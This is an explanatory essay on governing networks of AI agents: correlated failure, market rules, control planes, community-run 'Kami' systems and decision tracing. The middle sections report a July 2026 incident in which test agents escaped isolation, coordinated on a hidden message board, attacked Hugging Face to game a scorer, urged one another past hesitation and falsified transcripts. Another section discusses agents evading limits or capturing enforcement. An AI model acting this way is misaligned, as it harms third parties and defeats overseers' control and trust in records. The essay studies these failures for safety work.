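Suppose ten shops each use an agent to set prices. Each owner tells the agent to maximise profit and not to contact the other shops. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. If the ten agents did the same, customers would pay cartel prices even though no agent had broken its instructions and a monitor would find no suspicious messages.

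Speed can also turn tolerable behaviour into a crisis. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. The trading programs were far simpler than today's agents, but they reacted to one another faster than people could intervene.

A group can also have abilities that its members lack. In one example from *Distributional AGI Safety*, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends. If the task were dangerous, a tester could correctly certify that each agent was unable to do it alone, even though the group could.

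The paper extends this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most plans are based on AGI arriving as one model from one developer. Tomašev and colleagues think it could first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that hire and consult one another, possibly without anyone noticing. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields. They present the patchwork as a hypothesis, but the smaller claim, that tests of individual agents can miss what the network can do, doesn't depend on it.

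### A thousand agents

Large numbers cause trouble even if the agents never interact. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each stays within its permitted scope with probability 0.999. If their failures are independent, so that one agent's failure has no bearing on another's, the chance that all of them stay in scope is:

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If a company runs 1,000 agents and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. To have a 99% chance that none stray, the company would need agents that stray only about once in 100,000 runs.

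The assumption of independence fails for copies of one model. They have the same training and therefore the same weaknesses, so a situation that defeats one copy will often defeat many. Suppose 1% of runs contain a problem that affects all 1,000 agents, and each agent strays with probability 0.1 in those runs and never in the others. Each agent still strays once in 1,000 runs on average, so tests of single agents give the same result as before.

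| | Independent failures | Copies with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of agents that stray per run** | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance that all 1,000 stay in scope** | 37% | 99% |
| **Chance that 50 or more stray in the same run** | Practically zero | About 1% |

The company with copies has fewer bad runs, but in a bad run about 100 agents stray at once. A security team that can easily stop one agent may not be able to stop 100, and after a long stretch without trouble, the company may think it has nothing to fix.

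Neither column accounts for agents influencing one another. If each agent that failed caused two others to fail, a single failure could spread to all 1,000 agents in nine rounds. The 0.999 would then describe only the initial failure.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

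METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how that isolation failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer judged their work, so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

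Communication made the agents more capable. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this, since the agent would have had no group to help.

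The agents also changed one another's decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

However, ordinary failures caused much of the damage. The agents escaped their isolation by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service. The main model involved was an internal research model. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat in complex ways had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training had then reinforced them. OpenAI had not applied its public products' safeguards to these tests or run its chain-of-thought monitors on them. In late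 May, one internal team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing safeguards. The instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same type of test. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company improved that monitoring after it knew what to look for, which biases the estimate in the monitoring's favour. METR's investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were effective, so OpenAI is the only source for both results.

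The main model already had a tendency to cheat, and communication made that tendency far more harmful, so the incident is not a clean example of safe models becoming dangerous together. OpenAI names four patterns of misbehaviour. An agent working alone could have gamed the score or persisted with impossible tasks, but communicating without permission and adopting other agents' goals require other agents.

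The details also fit the example of copies with a shared weakness. In a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) estimates that only about 5% of the activity came from another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from copies of the internal model. The agents also tended to get stuck on the same problems. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. However, some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and declined to join.

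These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too much for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that METR calls "often-unreliable". The broad numbers are probably more reliable than the finer classifications of what each message was about.

### Dividing the work

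One way to design a network of agents is to limit what each part does. In 2019 Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many services working together, each confined to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. For example, one service might translate a contract, another check it against the law and a third estimate its cost. None of them would need lasting goals of its own.

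Drexler's later open agency model arranges AI systems more like the departments of an organisation. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan. If a hospital used this model to shorten its waiting lists, the system that proposed closing a clinic would have no power to close it.

Separating the roles helps only if the systems fail independently, and a planner and a critic built from the same model may fail in the same way. The systems also have to stay within their roles while they run. In July, OpenAI's agents each had one bounded task, but some dropped it to pursue the group's aims once they could communicate.

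### A market with rules

*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes governing agents through a market. It combines trading rules with minimum standards for each agent, live monitoring and outside regulation. It assumes that each measure will sometimes fail and that the others will catch what it misses. This works only if the measures mostly fail for different reasons, a condition that copies of one model don't meet.

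Suppose a firm wants to offer an agent that analyses sales data. The agent first needs a certificate showing that it resists attacks, and its owner has to register under a verified legal identity. The agent registers as a data analyst, so the market's software lets it query certain databases and blocks all other actions. Before it takes on a high-stakes job, it pays a deposit. When it delivers the work, a program checks the result against the contract and releases the payment only if the work passes. If quality is hard to measure, another AI system judges it. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

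The deposit works like the penalty in a prisoner's dilemma, so it too has to be larger if the overseer catches fewer cheats. But a deposit deters only an agent that acts for its own gain or its owner's, so it might not have deterred the July agents that risked their own tasks to help the group.

Other rules protect the market as a whole. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee based on how closely its entries resemble existing ones. Small taxes on interactions would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. If activity surged suddenly, circuit breakers would first slow down the agents involved and, in an emergency, pause all nonessential activity. Barriers would divide the market so that an agent that runs code could reach an agent with access to data only through a slow,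 monitored gateway.

A circuit breaker can respond only to traffic that it measures. OpenAI did not allow its isolated agents to message each other, so a thousand messages within hours should have tripped almost any breaker. But the agents sent them through a service that OpenAI provided for another purpose.

*Virtual Agent Economies* considers how permeable a market of AI agents should be, meaning how closely it should connect to the human economy. A sealed market would be useless because its agents could do nothing for people, but a crash in a fully open one could spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate currency, which owners could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to develop by accident unless somebody intervenes. Limiting permeability is a collective action problem because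 no single actor controls it. A firm that held back its own agents would bear the cost of doing so, and its rivals' agents could still cause a crash.

### Reputation and fair shares

Strangers trading in a market also need a way to judge one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a marketplace could give an agent a digitally signed credential for, say, 500 completed sales. A buyer on another platform could check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace that issued it. If the agent later broke the rules, a regulator could have the credential revoked. A stricter system would make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents, so removal from the register would be a serious punishment.

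*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) objects that a good record can mislead, because an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. It proposes tying an agent's permissions to audits that try to make the agent accept false information or break its constraints. These audits would test an individual agent better than its record does, but auditors would also need to test it among other agents, since the July agent that first paused went ahead after another agent messaged it.

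Even honest agents could produce unfair results. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a preliminary study in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People with the best agents could therefore gain a little in each of thousands of small transactions. As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent would start with the same budget and bid for shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. If two agents wanted the same hotel room, one could give up the room in return for credits and spend them on something its user valued more. The result would count as fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

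Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at bidding. People who have no agent, or don't want one to act for them, would also need another way to take part.

The same markets could serve public goals, in what the paper calls "mission economies". For example, a government might pay agents in the special currency for progress on plastic pollution. The paper notes that critics say such programmes choose favoured solutions too early and harm one goal while pursuing another. Agents could also find ways to earn the reward without making progress.

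### Infrastructure between agents

Chan and colleagues propose technical systems and shared protocols that would sit outside the agents. These would build on existing internet infrastructure and would not require a new market. Some would link actions to particular agents and their owners. Others would shape how agents interact or help people detect and repair harm.

Suppose malicious text spreads from agent to agent through a travel-booking site and makes each one book unwanted rooms. If the site handles agents through a separate channel, it can close that channel while people keep using the ordinary website. Other agents that notice the strange bookings can file incident reports, and a rollback system can then cancel the bookings. An oversight layer, which flags unusual actions and lets a person or trusted program reject them, might have stopped some of the bookings before they were made.

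Chan and colleagues also propose commitment devices, which make promises enforceable. In the earlier example of two firms tempted to skip safety tests, each could sign a contract to test as long as the other does, with a penalty for breaking it. But sellers could also use such a contract to enforce an agreement to keep prices high, which would hurt outsiders.

Each remedy has drawbacks. Rollbacks can't reverse harm from a robot, and merchants may resist a system that lets customers' agents undo orders unpredictably. Easy rollbacks could also make developers and users less careful, because someone else would pay for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest addressing this with insurance, under which users who want access to rollbacks would pay a premium or part of the loss.

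An oversight layer helps the first company that installs it, but an identity scheme is harder to get adopted because it is of little use until other companies recognise it. Once everyone depends on a protocol, replacing it can take years, even if it has a known flaw. For example, the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, does not verify their claims. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that checks such claims.

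*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this infrastructure as increasingly important, but the tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature. A company would need those tools after an incident like the one in July.

### One control plane

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025) take a more centralised approach in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*. A single layer, the control plane, oversees every interaction among an organisation's AI components, information systems and staff. It checks each action against machine-readable policies, sends uncertain or high-risk cases to people who can overrule the system, and records data flows and decisions in a ledger.

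Kang and colleagues' ten criteria depend on one another. For instance, people can't control a system that doesn't enforce their policies, and nobody can verify the enforcement without records. The researchers illustrate the framework with examples from medicine, finance and industry.

A control plane is simpler to run than a market because one operator sets the rules, so it could suit a hospital or a bank. Rival firms would first have to agree on the operator, a difficulty the Cognitive Senate Architecture also has with its governance kernels. Central control isn't enough even within one firm. OpenAI owned the systems its agents ran on, but the agents still communicated without its permission. A control plane would have stopped them only if it had covered the service they used to communicate.

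### Can capable agents evade the rules?

Supporters of single-model safety can reply that network rules will do little to restrain models capable of deception or evasion. *Distributional AGI Safety* accepts much of this argument. It says that the market's effectiveness depends on the agents in it, and it requires each agent to be individually aligned, meaning that the agent reliably pursues the goals its developers and users intend.

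Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit, like the patient attacker in the earlier risk-score example. They would therefore keep some limits secret and change them over time, as financial auditors do with their checks. This makes the limits harder to evade, but an honest owner would also find it harder to know in advance what is allowed. Agents might also overwhelm human reviewers with requests or manipulate the AI judges. In the worst case, a group of agents could take over the enforcement system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

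In the July incident, agents studied ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all small in scale. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since they were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Still, any rule that relies on records, including reputation and deposits, could fail if agents became good at falsification.

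OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the best argument for improving individual models first. In the example of 1,000 independent agents, a reduction of that size would raise the chance of a clean run from 37% to 99%. No network rule discussed here has been shown to have a comparable effect. But the figure does not measure how well the same safeguards would work when hundreds of other agents were urging a model to join them.

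OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but a model can follow that training only if the network gives it a way to tell which instructions are authorised. The agent that received "GO" had no reliable way to check whether the sender had any authority. A digital signature that only the operator could produce would have let the agent check, provided it didn't ignore the signature.

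Few experiments have applied network rules to real agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their own measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. The closest test is *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which examines whether an investigator can trace a misbehaving agent to its owner. The investigator places a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, in content the agent will read. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the canary and identify the account.

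The experiment used real-world agents with two kinds of canary. Simple canaries, made from particular words, were detected almost every time when nobody was trying to hide. To trace owners who are trying to hide, the method puts the signal in the meaning of the text, so that it survives paraphrasing. These canaries withstood the attacks in the experiment, and an owner who filtered out or corrupted the marked content also made the agent worse at its task. This suggests that a rule can survive evasion if evading it does enough harm to the evader. But the experiment tested only the tracing of agents, not prices, deposits or circuit breakers. The method also needs a supplier with records to search, so it would not identify someone who runs an agent entirely on their own computer.

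## How does a federation of community-run AI differ from a corporate platform?

On a corporate platform, one company controls the model, the machines it runs on, the users' data and the rules, and it can change any of them without asking its users. A federation would divide those powers among many local institutions, such as libraries, which would run small AI systems and connect them through open protocols. Users would have more say and could leave more easily, but the federation would probably still depend on large companies for its most capable models.

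### Four kinds of control

Whoever controls the model decides how to train it and when to replace it. Whoever controls the infrastructure decides which computers run the model and can switch them off. Control of the data covers what users type and what the system has stored about them. Whoever controls the rules decides who may use the system and on what terms.

| | Corporate platform | Federation |
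|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The company trains it and decides when to replace it | Each local body chooses one, usually trained elsewhere, and can swap it |
| **Infrastructure** | The company's machines, or those it rents | The local body's machines where possible |
| **Users' data** | On the company's systems, under its terms | With the local body and the user, who can take it elsewhere |
| **Rules** | The company writes and changes them, within the law | A community board does, within a charter and agreements with other members |

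Stanger describes the leading AI firms as "centralized three times over", because each trains the model, owns the infrastructure and revises the rules alone. This slightly oversimplifies, since she also mentions a laboratory that has committed to buying $250 billion of services from one cloud provider and so doesn't own all its infrastructure. That doesn't help the laboratory's users, who have no say over either company.

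A vendor that writes an agent's permissions and can revise them still controls the agent, even when the agent runs on the user's own laptop.

A federation would also start without leading models of its own. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that the research behind today's chatbots began in publicly funded universities. But by 2022, industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

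### Stanger's four promises

Stanger proposes an architecture that would make four promises: tiering, privacy, federation and portability.

Under tiering, people would have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, such as help with synthesising a pathogen. Less dangerous capabilities would stay open to everyone. She compares the check to a driver's licence, which establishes identity but doesn't require an oath of allegiance. She doesn't specify who would decide which capabilities are dangerous, and that person or body could require the check for a good deal of ordinary chemistry.

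Under the privacy promise, operators would prove what software their machines are running without being able to read what users do on them. Her example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of its server software in a transparency log. The server's hardware signs a statement identifying the version it is running, and the phone sends its encrypted request only if that version appears in the log. This establishes which program is running, but someone still has to inspect that program, and everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker.

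Tiered access and privacy conflict to some extent. A licence establishes who a user is, but an operator that cannot read requests won't notice when a licensed user starts asking how to spread a disease. The operator could run an automatic misuse filter inside the sealed system and prove that the filter is switched on, but outsiders would struggle to learn how often it makes mistakes.

In a federation, no single company would control the whole system, and local stewards would answer to the communities that use them. The closest existing model is the American public library system, where about 9,000 locally governed libraries share catalogues and lend to one another without a company controlling the network.

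Portability would let users take their accumulated context to another provider, as they can take a phone number to another carrier. Stanger considers this the promise that turns the others into rights, because a provider has to take complaints more seriously if users can leave.

Moving an AI assistant's context to another provider is harder than moving a phone number, which every carrier reads in the same way. Past conversations and saved notes are text, so another company's model can read them, and some services already let users download them. But if the provider has adjusted its model to suit the user, those adjustments are changes to the model's internal numbers and won't work in a model with different ones. The new provider would have to recreate them from the text. The conversations may also contain other people's secrets, and those people haven't agreed to the move.

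A user who leaves a social network loses touch with everyone who stays. Utah's Digital Choice Act addresses this by requiring platforms to let users move their network of contacts through open protocols, according to Civic AI, the website of a project that supplied much of Stanger's design. The same problem will arise with AI assistants if people come to use them mainly in groups.

### The Kami

The local unit in this federation is a "Kami", a small AI system that serves one community for one purpose and for a limited time. The name stands for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and is also the Japanese word for a spirit that, in the Shinto tradition, inhabits a particular place. The idea comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford. They introduced the wider framework, which applies the ethics of care to AI,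 in the podcast *6-Pack of Care* (2025).

The rules on Civic AI limit every Kami by design, through a contract that states its purpose and end date and caps its computing power, its reach and how long it keeps data. Infrastructure outside the Kami would verify that it stays within these caps, so that the system doesn't report on itself, and exceeding one would trigger a pause and a review. A Kami could take on new work only with new authorization and local consent. Its operators would rehearse handing over its work twice a year.

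In Tang and Green's example, a town sets up a Kami for flood relief. The software is licensed for six weeks and deletes personal data after 90 days unless people choose to transfer it. When a housing problem crosses the town's border, the Kami passes it to a regional steward and records why. In the sixth week it gives its maps, tests and institutional records to the housing office and shuts down, but the town still has a duty to help flooded residents.

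The designers recognise that a Kami could become too powerful even while doing only its assigned job. If the flood Kami held the only current list of habitable houses, for example, the town could hardly switch it off on schedule. They propose independent audits of each Kami's resources and a board that monitors what it can do. They also worry that builders will grow attached to the Kami they make and resist retiring them, so named stewards would have term limits.

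Civic AI's *Inside the Kami* argues that narrow systems are better on technical grounds too. It draws on the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, who wants models that describe the world without pursuing goals, and Yann LeCun, who favours specialised systems. Part of the case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single algorithm is best at every class of problem. This support is weaker than it appears, because the theorem averages over all possible problems, including vast numbers that nobody will ever face. A general model can still beat a specialist on the problems people actually have. The essay is more persuasive on questions that engineering cannot settle, such as who has the right to authorise a Kami or how to stop a monopoly from using one.

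Tang describes a Kami as running on an ordinary laptop, where it keeps its memory and record of sources. The community can replace its language model, so it doesn't have to depend on any one supplier. People without a laptop with 16 gigabytes of RAM could use an outside service that promises to keep no data. A company would then control the model and the machines again, although the Kami's memory would stay local.

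One working example, jdd-kami, needed much more hardware. DemocracyNext's *Democracy Needs AI That Listens* describes the system, which Tang developed with Tenzin Yangtso. Its setup starts with a specialised Nvidia computer or a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory, which DemocracyNext calls a significant investment. With this setup, the same prompt always gives the same result, so people can inspect and dispute it.

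The evidence on how communities would live with Kamis is thin. *Kami of the Commons* (Hu, 2026) describes a speculative design workshop in which 15 participants imagined AI stewards for families, shared knowledge and natural resources. The participants identified opportunities and dangers, but such a workshop collects ideas and does not measure how a system performs.

### The county historical society

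Stanger imagines a county historical society with a Kami that can answer questions about a century of local records, including deeds, land surveys, the weekly newspaper and oral histories on decaying cassettes. A resident goes to the library to trace her grandmother's farm. Every answer cites the box and folder that hold the source, so she can look at it herself.

She then notices that a photograph has the wrong date. Her correction goes into the society's archive, where the next visitor will benefit from it. If she had corrected a commercial chatbot instead, the company might have used her correction in training or ignored it, and it would not have reached the archive. The Kami's charter lasts three years and caps its computing power. Unless the society's board votes to renew the charter, the Kami shuts down, but the deeds and newspapers remain in the archive.

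A company's service normally continues until the company ends it, whereas the Kami ends unless its community decides to keep it. A board could still renew the Kami every three years without much thought, as boards often do with contracts.

Suppose the records also reveal that a prominent family acquired the farm by fraud, and the society's board tells the Kami not to discuss it. The resident can take her questions and notes to another provider, but no other provider has the cassettes, so portability doesn't protect her from a local body that controls the only copy of something she needs. Tang and Green accept that boundedness can become insularity. She would need a right of appeal to someone outside the county.

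The society might also want payment when others use its collection. Stanger cites Wikimedia's finding that human visits to Wikipedia fell while the bandwidth used by AI crawlers rose by 50%. Under the scheme described on Civic AI, communities would bargain collectively over which knowledge an AI system may use. When a Kami used that knowledge to solve a problem, its record of sources would serve as an invoice, and a fund set up in advance would pay the community. Someone would have to decide how much each source contributed to the answer.

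### Can a company oversee itself?

Stanger wants civil society to found the federation because she thinks a company controls any overseer it creates. Her main example is the Oversight Board of Meta, Facebook's owner. The board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about the rules do not. Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days.

Meta's January 2025 changes ended third-party fact-checking only in the United States, but also relaxed the rules on hateful speech. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented them as a return to the company's roots in free expression and blamed governments and established media for pushing for more and more censorship. Ortutay (2025) reports in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that he also named "recent elections" as a catalyst. Many observers thought he wanted to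 please the incoming Trump administration.

Meta's Oversight Board at first welcomed the change to fact-checking. In *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, Aswad, McConnell and colleagues noted that many American users saw the old programme as politically biased. But in April, the board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", with no public information about any human rights checks. The board made 17 recommendations, including an assessment of the new rules' effects on immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people.

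On the same day, the board overruled Meta and ordered it to remove three posts that had advocated violence during the 2024 riots in Britain and two anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany. So the board could overturn Meta's decisions on particular posts, but it had no power over the choice of rules.

The Oversight Board still has considerable influence on Meta's rules. According to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, Meta has implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. In its annual report for 2024, the Board listed 46 that Meta had declined and 26 that it had omitted or reframed. A clearer notification counts the same as a change to the hate speech policy in these figures, so they don't show how often Meta gave way on something it cared about.

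Meta consulted its Oversight Board before extending Community Notes, its crowdsourced replacement for fact-checking, outside the United States. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that the board recommended excluding some countries or delaying the launch there, for example where there was armed conflict or a major election was approaching, but did not tell Meta to stop.

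The board also depends on Meta's money. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports a further payment in May 2026. Shortly before that, Platformer reported that Meta was considering withdrawing its funding altogether. An overseer in that position may avoid some disputes with its funder even if nobody tells it to.

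Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

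That is how a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would reason, though a firm that simply wanted to keep training could give the same explanation. Either way, a more independent board at Anthropic would not have changed what its rivals did, but a rule that bound all the firms might have.

Companies can also restrain themselves without a binding rule. In April 2026, two months after the revision, Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it to the public. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone. The two cases support a narrower claim than hers, that companies can oversee individual decisions, sometimes well, but keep the power to change the rules when the rules become burdensome.

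A federation would not remove that power. It would give some users an alternative to Meta or Anthropic, but would have no authority to make either company keep a promise.

### Who controls the protocols?

An open protocol is a published set of rules that anyone can use to exchange messages. One example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI models to outside tools and data. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recalls that chatbot companies seemed to be competing to become the dominant platform, as Windows did for personal computers. In his view, MCP made the market look more like the web, where many can succeed.

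The historical society can use MCP to connect its catalogue to one model. If the supplier raises its price, the society can switch to another model that supports MCP and keep the same connection, which makes it less dependent on the supplier. But MCP doesn't transfer the resident's conversations or preferences, and being able to move those matters most to her.

A company can also keep its power by controlling what happens on top of an open protocol. In O'Reilly's example, Booking.com and Airbnb can both connect to ChatGPT on equal terms, but OpenAI decides which one a user sees. OpenAI says commercial considerations play no part in that choice, but O'Reilly is skeptical.

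The main agent protocols no longer belong to the companies that created them. In 2025 Google gave its Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another, to the non-profit Linux Foundation. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. No single company can now close either protocol to its rivals. But large technology companies provide much of the funding and many of the engineers, and the libraries and unions in Stanger's plan have no guaranteed seat.

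The early Internet Engineering Task Force offers a different model. Anyone could propose a standard, but they had to bring working versions that could communicate with each other, and nobody could force others to adopt the standard. O'Reilly credits this process with producing better protocols than the telephone industry's formal committees did, but it favours people who have the resources to write the software.

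### Capability, drift and custody

A federation's small systems may not be good enough for some tasks. The historical society mostly needs a system that finds documents and cites them correctly, which a modest model can do. But if an attacker uses a leading model against a hospital, the hospital may need an equally capable model to defend itself. Tang and Green would divide large problems such as cancer among several Kamis, with one simulating proteins and another helping clinics share what they know. Somebody would still have to train the protein model, and checks on each Kami's charter would miss anything that several Kamis could do only together. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal regard open and federated AI as viable, but find that its influence is limited because a few companies control data hosting and large-scale computing.

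Federations can also drift back towards a few large hosts. Anyone may run an email server, yet a large share of people and organisations use Google or Microsoft. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to meet Google's requirements for authentication and unsubscribing. The rules reduce spam, but they also show that one large host can set terms for senders on other servers. New users of Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, found it confusing to choose a server, so in 2023 its official app began to steer them to the largest one, which Mastodon's own developers run.

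The same could happen to Kamis. A library with two staff members would probably rather rent one than maintain its own. If most libraries rented from the same three companies, those companies could change the terms for nearly everyone. The libraries' right to leave would be of little use unless another host had room for them. Civic AI includes a dashboard to track how many stewards there are and how easily users can leave, which would detect a shift toward a few companies but not reverse it.

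The most dangerous capabilities may need central custody even in a federation. Tiering works by checking people before they use a model. Anyone with a copy of the model on their own machine can remove the check, so whoever enforces the top tier has to guard the model itself. In their answers to objections on Civic AI, Tang and Green argue that thousands of locally owned systems are harder to capture than one, because they have no central point to attack. That is a good argument about political power, but when a model can help make a pathogen, every extra copy is another one to steal. A federation would therefore probably run its ordinary services locally and rely on a few custodians for the most dangerous models, and the libraries would have no more control over those custodians than anyone else.

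### Spreading ownership instead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI and sell shares to people, governments and funds around the world. The host government would regulate these companies and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise the companies. The data centres could be spread over several countries, so that a host that broke its promise would not hold all of them.

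Bostrom thinks this model is more likely to be adopted than a new international body, because it relies on established property law and gives powerful people a reason to support it. A rival state could buy up to perhaps 20% of the company, and might then be less inclined to race against it. He calls the model very imperfect and considers the present situation a rough version of it.

He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project. His measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If the United States nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would share all of it:

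1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the benefits further. People too poor to buy shares would have little direct influence, though charities or national funds could invest on their behalf.

These figures cover share ownership, and votes may be distributed differently. In Bostrom's example, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share, which might go to founders, carries 1,000. One Class C share would outvote 999 Class A shares, so a founder with a thousandth of the company could control it. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

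Open investment would change very little for the resident tracing her grandmother's farm. The company would still hold her conversations and set the terms, and her one share would not affect either. But open investment has the advantage of addressing the companies that build the most capable models, which a federation of libraries would leave unchanged. The two could coexist, with a widely owned company supplying models to locally run Kamis. The libraries would then need to be able to switch suppliers, which they could not do if a single company bought up its competitors, as in one version of Bostrom's plan.

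## How would AI decisions be traced, and what would the record prove?

Each person or agent involved in a decision would sign a statement of what it did and on whose authority, and an independent log would store the statements so that nobody could alter them unnoticed. The record can prove that an entry is unchanged, where it is in the log and which key signed it. It can't prove that the entry is true, that the decision was sensible or that everything was recorded.

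### One purchase, two agents

Alglave (2026) asks in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* whether a personal agent sent to buy a plane ticket might drain its owner's savings. Suppose Maya tells her AI assistant on Monday to buy a return ticket to Lisbon by Friday for no more than $400. The assistant passes the job to a travel company's booking agent, which buys a ticket for $380. To trace the purchase, an investigator would need five things from each step.

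| | Maya authorises the assistant | The assistant delegates | The booking agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Maya and the assistant | The assistant and the booking agent | The booking agent and the airline |
| **Authority** | One ticket, up to $400, by Friday | The same limits, with a link to Maya's permission | Links to both permissions |
| **Inputs** | Maya's request | Her calendar and preferences | The fares and terms it read |
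| **Action** | Grants permission | Passes on the task | Pays $380 |
| **Time** | Monday, 9:00 | Monday, 9:01 | Monday, 9:03 |

Orban argues in *Civilizational Metamaterials* that every running copy of an agent needs its own cryptographic identity, tied to its operator's but distinct from it. If the travel company runs 5,000 copies under one key, the record will identify the company but not the copy that made a mistake. He also wants permission to be traceable without gaps from the person who originally gave it through every agent that acts on it.

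That line is easiest to break when one agent hands a task to another. Alglave warns against "silent widening", in which permissions grow as agents pass them on. If the assistant asks the booking agent to "arrange Maya's travel" and leaves out the price limit, the booking agent can buy a $2,000 ticket without exceeding the permission it received. One remedy is for the bank to refuse any payment that doesn't fit every permission in the chain. It would then reject the $2,000 payment for exceeding Maya's original limit.

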